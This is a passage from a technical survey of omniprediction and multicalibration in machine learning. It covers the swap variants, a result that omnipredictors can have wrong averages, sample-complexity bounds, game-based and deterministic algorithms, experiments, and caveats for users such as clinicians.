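Swap multicalibration is sufficient by the same kind of argument that proved the 2021 theorem. That proof compares p with c separately within each part of the partition, so it still works if the loss and the rule change from one part to the next.

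To prove necessity, suppose that some rule c_v has correlation a(v) with the errors among cases with prediction v. The adversary can replace v with v + a(v)c_v(x), which lowers the squared error among those cases by at least a(v)². If the swap multicalibration error is α, the overall gain is at least α². So if a predictor's squared error exceeds this adversary's by at most ε, its swap multicalibration error is at most √ε, which in turn limits how far its loss can exceed the adversary's under every convex loss in the family.

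### Swapping changes multicalibration little and omniprediction a lot

Ordinary multicalibration limits the average error of each c, but different rules may fail at different predicted values. In a large class, every value could be bad for some rule. Rounding the predictions to a grid of width δ largely removes this possibility, because it leaves only 1/δ values. If p is multicalibrated with error α, the rounded predictor is swap multicalibrated with error at most

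2√(α/δ) + δ.

For example, if α = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.03 and no prediction moves by more than 0.01. The standard algorithms don't need this step, because they already search for violations separately at each predicted value.

Omniprediction is different. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two fair bits, each −1 or 1.

| x1 | x2 | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
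| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 |

This predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate for both bits, so it is an omnipredictor for the losses g(t) − yt. It has the lowest squared error of any weighted sum of the bits and a constant. But an adversary in the swap game can use (1 + x1)/8 where the prediction is 1/8 and (7 − x1)/8 where it is 7/8. These are the true probabilities, and using them reduces the squared error by 1/64. An ordinary rival cannot make both corrections, because it must give x1 the same weight everywhere and the corrections need opposite signs.

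The example also shows that loss OI does not imply swap omniprediction, since its predictor satisfies loss OI for squared error. Swap omniprediction does not imply loss OI either. The constant prediction on the parity data is a swap omnipredictor, because swapping gives the adversary nothing new when there is only one predicted value, but it fails loss OI for the fourth-power loss.

Swap loss OI, which applies the loss OI tests with a separate loss and rule for each predicted value, is stronger than both. For a class of bounded, Lipschitz losses that includes squared error, swap loss OI is equivalent to swap multicalibration for the functions ∂l(c(x)).

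### Plain omniprediction does not need a correct average

In 2023, the position for convex losses was this:

| Guarantee | Sufficient condition | Also necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | Multicalibration for C | Open |
| Loss OI | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for ∂l(c(x)) | Open |
| Swap omniprediction | Swap multicalibration for C | Yes |
| Swap loss OI | Swap multicalibration for ∂l(c(x)) | Yes |

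Gopalan and colleagues suspected that plain omniprediction does not require multicalibration, since plain omniprediction is weaker than the swap version. A weaker condition, such as calibration or multiaccuracy, could still have been necessary. In October 2026 Casacuberta and colleagues ruled out both by showing that an omnipredictor's mean prediction can differ from the overall frequency of the event by 1/4. Calibration and multicalibration would each force the two to agree, as would multiaccuracy whenever C contains the constant function 1.

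Their proof has three steps.

**Moving an omnipredictor's predictions towards the true probabilities preserves omniprediction.** Suppose q is an omnipredictor, and r(x) lies between q(x) and p*(x) for every x. Then r is an omnipredictor with the same error. Fix a loss l and an x where q < r ≤ p*. Let D(s) be the extra expected loss from taking the action k_l(q) rather than k_l(r) when the event has probability s. The action k_l(q) is best at s = q, so D(q) ≤ 0, and k_l(r) is best at s = r, so D(r) ≥ 0. Since D is a straight line in s and does not fall from q to r, it does not fall from r to p* either. Hence D(p*) ≥ 0, and r does at least as well as q. The case q > p* works the same way. The result holds for every family L and class C, without convexity.

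**This step corrects only one kind of error.** Suppose q differs from p* by at least α on average. Either its overestimates or its underestimates account for at least α/2 of that. Let q′ equal q wherever q makes the larger kind of error, and p* everywhere else. By the first step, q′ is still an omnipredictor. Its errors all point in the same direction, so they cannot cancel, and its mean differs from the mean of p* by at least α/2.

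**An omnipredictor can be far from the truth.** Let f be a yes-or-no function that is very hard for C, meaning that no c in C has a correlation above ε with f(x) − 1/2. If y = f(x), the constant prediction 1/2 is multicalibrated with error ε, so it is an omnipredictor for convex Lipschitz losses with error proportional to ε. Yet it differs from the truth by 1/2 in every case, so the second step gives an omnipredictor whose mean is wrong by at least 1/4.

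The parity data provide an instance. Let C contain the single bits, and predict 1 where y = 1 and 1/2 where y = 0. The mean prediction is 3/4 and the true mean is 1/2. The overestimate is just as large within every group that a single bit defines, such as the cases with x1 = 1. And among the cases with a prediction of 1/2, the event never happens. Even so, no loss is higher than with the constant prediction 1/2, which was already an omnipredictor:

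| Loss | 1/2 for everyone | 1 where y = 1, 1/2 where y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| False alarm 1, miss 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False alarm 1, miss 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False alarm 9, miss 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

(At equal costs, a prediction of exactly 1/2 leads to acting, as in the earlier definition of k_l.)

The example is artificial because the predictor has to recognize parity, which no rule in C can do. But other hard functions give similar predictors. A counting argument shows that a hard function f exists whenever the rules in C have short descriptions and the cases are varied enough. Whether f can also be efficiently computable depends on plausible but unproven assumptions from complexity theory.

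The result concerns the definition of omniprediction. Algorithms that work through multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy still produce accurate averages, because those conditions require them. The omniprediction guarantee alone does not ensure accurate averages, either for the whole population or for any group.

### Loss OI does need calibrated multiaccuracy

Casacuberta and colleagues also showed that for loss OI, by contrast, decision OI and hypothesis OI are together sufficient and, under a mild condition, necessary.

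Loss OI implies both decision OI and hypothesis OI if the loss has a neutral action, meaning an action t with l(1, t) = l(0, t), and C contains the rule that always takes it. The neutral action is 1/2 for squared error and 0 for the logistic loss. When this constant rule is used as c in the loss OI test, its loss is the same whatever the outcome, so it cancels when one compares the real and simulated worlds. This leaves the difference between the two worlds in the loss from acting on p, which is the quantity decision OI bounds. Loss OI with error α therefore implies decision OI with error α. Adding the loss from acting on p back to the test for any other c gives hypothesis OI with error at most 2α.

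Without a condition like this, the claim would be false. For example, no action can affect the loss l(y, t) = y. Every predictor passes the loss OI test because all actions have the same loss, but decision OI would still require p to have the correct mean. To fix this, one can choose any action t0 and subtract ∂l(t0)y from the loss, which makes t0 neutral without changing the difference in loss between any two actions.

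The odd predictor on the parity data shows that loss OI requires more than omniprediction. Under squared error, the predictor has a lower average loss than the rule that always answers 0, by 5/8 on simulated outcomes but only 3/8 on real outcomes. Having the lower loss on real outcomes is enough for omniprediction, but the predictor fails loss OI because the two gaps differ by 1/4.

Casacuberta and colleagues conclude that there are more omnipredictors than predictors with loss OI. Most known algorithms are designed to achieve loss OI, so they may do more than omniprediction requires.

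The equivalence is compatible with Gibbs and Tibshirani's theorem that calibrated multiaccuracy takes more data than loss OI, because the two results use different measures of calibration. Gibbs and Tibshirani use the expected calibration error, which allows any weighting of the predicted values. Loss OI requires calibration only for the weights ∂l(k_l(p)) that come from losses in L, which is a much weaker requirement for some families of losses.

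## What the guarantee costs and what it promises a user

Omniprediction, calibration and multiaccuracy all involve averages over the true distribution. A learner can only estimate these averages from samples, and the number of samples n it needs depends on the class C and on which condition it has to satisfy.

### Competing with every rule, or with a limited class

Gibbs and Tibshirani study proper losses, which score probability forecasts and are lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. Any decision problem gives a proper loss if each forecast p is scored by the loss from the action k_l(p). A predictor that does well for all proper losses between 0 and 1 therefore serves every user whose losses stay in that range.

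Suppose first that C contains every possible rule, so the best rival is p* itself. Let d = E|p(x) − p*(x)| be the average distance between the predictor and the truth. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that the largest excess loss, over all these proper losses, lies between d²/210 and 2d. Keeping the excess loss small for every user therefore requires an accurate estimate of p*. If x has k numerical components and we assume only that p* is Lipschitz, d shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)) in the worst case. At that rate, with ten components, halving d takes 2^12 = 4,096 times as many samples.

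A smaller class makes the problem manageable. VC dimension is the usual measure of the size of a class of yes-or-no rules. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x ≥ t" have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single case either way but can never label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". Linear classifiers with k features have VC dimension k + 1.

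No method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of √(VC/n), even for classification error. Classification error is a proper loss, so the same limit applies to omniprediction. Methods based on two-player games reach this limit up to logarithmic factors, so serving all users takes about as much data as serving one.

Calibrated multiaccuracy requires more data. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that its error cannot fall faster than √(VC/n) + n^(−2/5), and the same limit holds for multicalibration. At n = 10,000 and VC dimension 1, ignoring constants, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.025. The second term is larger only when the VC dimension is below n^(1/5), or about 6 here, and for richer classes most of the data is needed to learn the class.

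Noarov and Roth report a newer, tighter result that multicalibration with error ε takes about 1/ε³ samples when the collection of groups is moderately large. Earlier algorithms for omniprediction needed far more samples. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) give a figure of 1/ε^10 for the original method, which used multicalibration. The table ignores constants, logarithms and the size of C.

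| Goal | Samples for error ε | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing a single loss | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Omniprediction by a game-based method | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy (lower bound) | 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration (best possible) | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Omniprediction by the original route | 1/ε^10 | 10^20 |

### Why calibration is expensive

To check that the event happens in 30% of the cases with prediction 0.3, a learner needs many such cases. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly over 100 predicted values, each value gets 100 cases, and an observed frequency near one half is typically off by about 0.05. With ten predicted values, the typical error falls to about 0.016. But multiaccuracy requires p to reproduce the correlations between the outcome and the functions in C, and ten values may be too coarse for that. This conflict produces the n^(−2/5) term, even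 when x is a single number and C contains only the function c(x) = x.

This cost comes from using the expected calibration error, as Casacuberta and colleagues point out. Okoroafor and colleagues use a weaker condition, proper calibration. Up to a factor of two, it is equivalent to requiring, for every threshold θ,

| E[s_θ(p(x)) (y − p(x))] | ≤ ε,

where s_θ is 1 for predictions below θ and −1 for those above it. This pools all the predictions on each side of the threshold, so the data requirement does not grow with the number of distinct predictions. It is also enough for decision OI, with error at most 2ε for every loss between −1 and 1.

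A hypothetical example shows how much weaker the condition is than full calibration. A predictor uses 100 equally common values between 0.2 and 0.8, and its errors alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 from one value to the next. Its expected calibration error is 0.1. On either side of any threshold the errors almost cancel, so the threshold error is at most 0.002. Someone who wants each forecast to match its observed frequency still has reason to require full calibration.

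### Learning by playing a game

Okoroafor and colleagues turn learning into a repeated game between a forecaster and a collection of tests. For each loss l and rule c, one test multiplies the error y − p by ∂l(c(x)), which checks multiaccuracy. For each threshold θ on a fine grid, another multiplies it by s_θ(p), which checks proper calibration. Every test enters twice, once with each sign, so that overestimates and underestimates both count. When L and C are finite, the method works like this:

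1. Give all tests equal weight.
2. Take the next case x. For each possible prediction p, let F(p) be the weighted sum of the multipliers, so that the weighted total of the test results will be F(p)(y − p).
3. Choose p before seeing y. If F(0) ≤ 0, predict 0, and if F(1) ≥ 0, predict 1. In both cases the total cannot be positive. Otherwise F changes sign between two neighboring grid values, and the forecaster picks one of them at random, with probabilities that make F average zero. The expected total is then close to zero whether y is 0 or 1.
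4. Observe y. Raise the weights of the tests with positive results and lower the others.
5. After the last sample, keep the prediction functions from all the rounds. For a new case, pick one of these functions at random and use its prediction.

The weight updates ensure that after T rounds with N tests, the worst test's total exceeds the weighted total by at most about √(T log N). The weighted total stays near zero, so the average result of every test is at most about √(log N / T). Going from a million tests to a trillion multiplies this bound by only √2.

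Guarantees on the training sample don't automatically carry over to new cases, because each prediction function depends on the samples before it. Okoroafor and colleagues address this by proving that the losses carry over, without proving the same for the multiaccuracy errors. Their method needs about d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension of the functions ∂l(c(x)), or a similar measure if these functions take more than two values.

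Keeping a weight for every rule is impractical when C is large. A second version instead calls a subroutine that finds the best thresholded rule in C, but for linear rules this is again the NP-hard problem of finding the best linear classifier.

Gibbs and Tibshirani simplify the game with a result of Ehm and colleagues. Apart from technicalities, every bounded proper loss is a weighted mixture of cutoff losses, which assign a loss of θ to a false alarm and 1 − θ to a miss, so the method only needs to do well at about √n cutoffs. It first fits the best rule in C for each cutoff, then plays the game against those rules only.

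### Removing the randomness

The game produces a randomized predictor. Noarov and Roth object that two identical people can receive different predictions and that randomness makes decisions harder to audit and reproduce. In Gibbs and Tibshirani's version, finding the distribution of predictions for one new case also requires solving a separate optimization problem for every training sample.

For proper losses, Gibbs and Tibshirani found a deterministic method with the same error rate. It combines the rules for different cutoffs directly and uses data to settle contradictions. Suppose the rule for cutoff 0.2 puts certain cases below 0.2, while the rule for cutoff 0.6 puts the same cases above 0.6. If the event happens in 40% of them, the combined predictor gives them a value between 0.2 and 0.6. Its average loss on these cases is then lower than that of either rule:

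| Cutoff loss | Original rule | Combined predictor |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| θ = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

A set of m rules can produce up to 2^m combinations of answers, too many to check one by one. The method therefore merges neighboring rules in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until one predictor remains, which takes four rounds for sixteen rules.

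In June 2026 Noarov and Roth extended deterministic prediction to much broader families of losses, and to multicalibration, while raising the sample size by at most logarithmic factors. A randomized predictor can be made deterministic by flipping its coins in advance, once for each possible case. This works if no case recurs, but it can fail when some cases are common. Suppose half of all cases are of type A, where y is always 0, and half are of type B, where y is always 1. A predictor gives A the value 1/3 with probability 2/3 and the value 2/3 otherwise, and gives B the value 2/3 with probability 2/3 and the value 1/3 otherwise. It is perfectly calibrated, because y is 1 in a third of the cases with prediction 1/3 and in two thirds of the cases with prediction 2/3. Fixing the coins gives each type a single prediction, and the expected calibration error is then at least 1/6.

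Noarov and Roth's algorithm estimates the event rate for each case that recurs in the data, with an interval that narrows as the case appears more often. It then restricts the game to predictions in or near that interval, which leaves little randomness for common cases. Each rare case carries little weight, so the algorithm can divide the rare cases into small cells and flip one coin per cell.

### Experiments

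The experiments in the loss OI paper by Gopalan and colleagues used synthetic data. Points with y = 0 came from two or four well-separated clusters, and points with y = 1 from the same clusters shifted by a distance of 1. The calibrated multiaccuracy algorithm used 3,000 points for regression and 1,000 for recalibration. The table adds four-cluster results in four and ten dimensions to the two-dimensional results given earlier, with the same kind of specialized linear models for comparison.

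| | Squared | Absolute | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dimensions, specialized models | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| 4 dimensions, calibrated multiaccuracy | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| 10 dimensions, specialized models | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| 10 dimensions, calibrated multiaccuracy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.22 |

The single predictor can beat the specialized models because it combines several linear rules with recalibration. These tests used plentiful data, so they did not show how well the method works with a small sample. Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier work in which full multicalibration often needed too much data to be practical on medium-sized real datasets. They estimate that calibrated multiaccuracy could easily need 100 times less data.

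Gibbs and Tibshirani compared that algorithm with their game and their deterministic method. Their simulation has one feature and a class C of linear forecasts:

| x | Share of cases | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 0.45 | 60% | 0.9 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0.4 |

The best linear rules for different cutoffs contradict each other here. For cutoff 0.35, the best rule correctly puts x = 0.05 below the cutoff. For cutoff 0.75, only the middle group belongs above, but a straight line cannot be above the cutoff in the middle and below it at both ends. The best rule therefore makes the mistake with the lowest loss, which is to put the smallest group, x = 0.05, above 0.75.

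The rules were fitted on 500 separate samples, and the results were averaged over 40 training sets, with 2,000 test points for each. Calibrated multiaccuracy had the highest error at every sample size. The game did better than the deterministic method on small samples, and the two were nearly equal on larger ones. The deterministic method was easier to tune because it always did best with its safety margin set to zero, whereas the game needed a well-chosen learning rate.

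Gibbs and Tibshirani's second experiment used forecasts from the M5 competition, in which contestants predicted daily sales at ten Walmart stores. The task was to predict whether a store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day, and C contained the forecasts of 43 contestants. They used 500 product-store pairs from day 7 to choose the best contestant for each cutoff, combined the chosen forecasts on data from day 14, and tested the result on day 21. They repeated this 20 times.

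Calibrated multiaccuracy again did worst, and even the best single contestant beat it. With 16 cutoffs, the game had almost no error after only 25 training samples. Gibbs and Tibshirani think this is because the mixture it uses before training already suits this problem.

These results favor the newer methods, but they come from one simulation and one sales dataset, with each method shown at its best setting. Neither paper tests what happens when people make decisions with the forecasts.

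### What a user can rely on

The guarantee concerns the average loss over the population. An excess loss of 0.01 could mean that every patient loses an extra 0.01, or that 1% of patients each lose an extra 1. The choice of C also limits how useful the guarantee is.

The user must also know the loss. Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, but the doctor assumes it is four times as bad and so sets the risk threshold for treatment at 0.2 instead of 0.1. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.15 then goes untreated. If a needless treatment has a loss of 1, the expected loss by the prediction is 1.35 without treatment and 0.85 with it. The guarantee covers the loss the doctor assumed, so it does not prevent this mistake.

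Finally, new cases must come from the same distribution as the training data. A predictor trained at one hospital has no guarantee at another with different patients. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) drop this assumption and let an adversary choose the cases and outcomes one at a time. Even if C contains only two linear rules, for any number of cases T, every forecaster faces some sequence and some proper loss between 0 and 1 for which its expected average loss exceeds that of the better rule by at least 1/12. The difficulty comes from losses that jump at an arbitrary cutoff. For proper losses of bounded slope, a forecaster can hold the growth of the total excess to about T^(1/3), so the average excess tends to zero.

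In November 2024, a contributor to Columbia University's statistics blog who signs as Jessica asked whether such predictors are achievable in practice. Jessica had heard several theorists suggest that communicating uncertainty was easy because one could just use a multicalibrated model, but objected that multicalibration obviously needs a lot of data. Jessica also asked what researchers should do when there are very many features or possible labels, as in some medical diagnosis, and noted that the field has far fewer empirical results than conformal prediction, another approach to measuring uncertainty.

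The game-based methods partly address the objection about data because they avoid multicalibration. They still need more samples as C grows, and a user with many features will usually want a large C.

Jessica also discusses medical papers that treat ordinary calibration as enough to ensure that decisions do no harm, and dismiss calibration for every combination of patient features as utopian. But a decision that does no harm can still be much worse than an available alternative. In the earlier example with groups A and B, a perfectly calibrated prediction did much worse than a simple rule when both kinds of error counted equally. Omniprediction rules out such gaps without requiring accuracy for every combination of features.

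In the comments, one reader warned that a model can be well calibrated overall and still lead to disproportionate treatment of a particular patient, and wanted every clinical project to begin by reviewing how people will use the predictions. Jessica agreed, but suspected that such reviews are rare. Another reader pointed to work by Elmachtoub and Grigas on training models directly on the loss from the final decision. That approach is simpler when there is one decision and its loss is known in advance.

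### Constraints, subgroups and more than two outcomes

A clinic with limited doses cannot decide whether to treat a patient from that patient's prediction alone, because the decision also depends on the other patients' risks. Hu and colleagues handle budget and group parity constraints by solving the whole allocation problem on a simulated population whose outcomes follow the predictor p. This requires the developer to know the groups in advance, and p must satisfy calibration and multiaccuracy, or for some losses multicalibration, within each group.

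*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) lets each user choose both a loss and a subgroup from a list fixed in advance. Its method needs about 1/ε² samples for a randomized predictor and 1/ε³ for a deterministic one. Noarov and Roth have since reduced the number for the deterministic predictor to about 1/ε². The error for a group making up a fraction q of the population is ε/√q, or about 4.5ε for a group of 5%.

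*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) extends the game from two outcomes to k, using about 1/ε^(k+1) samples. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, that is 10,000 samples for three outcomes and 100 billion for ten, which supports Jessica's doubt about diagnosis with many labels. Any method that, like this one, goes through calibration and multiaccuracy needs a number of samples that grows exponentially in k.
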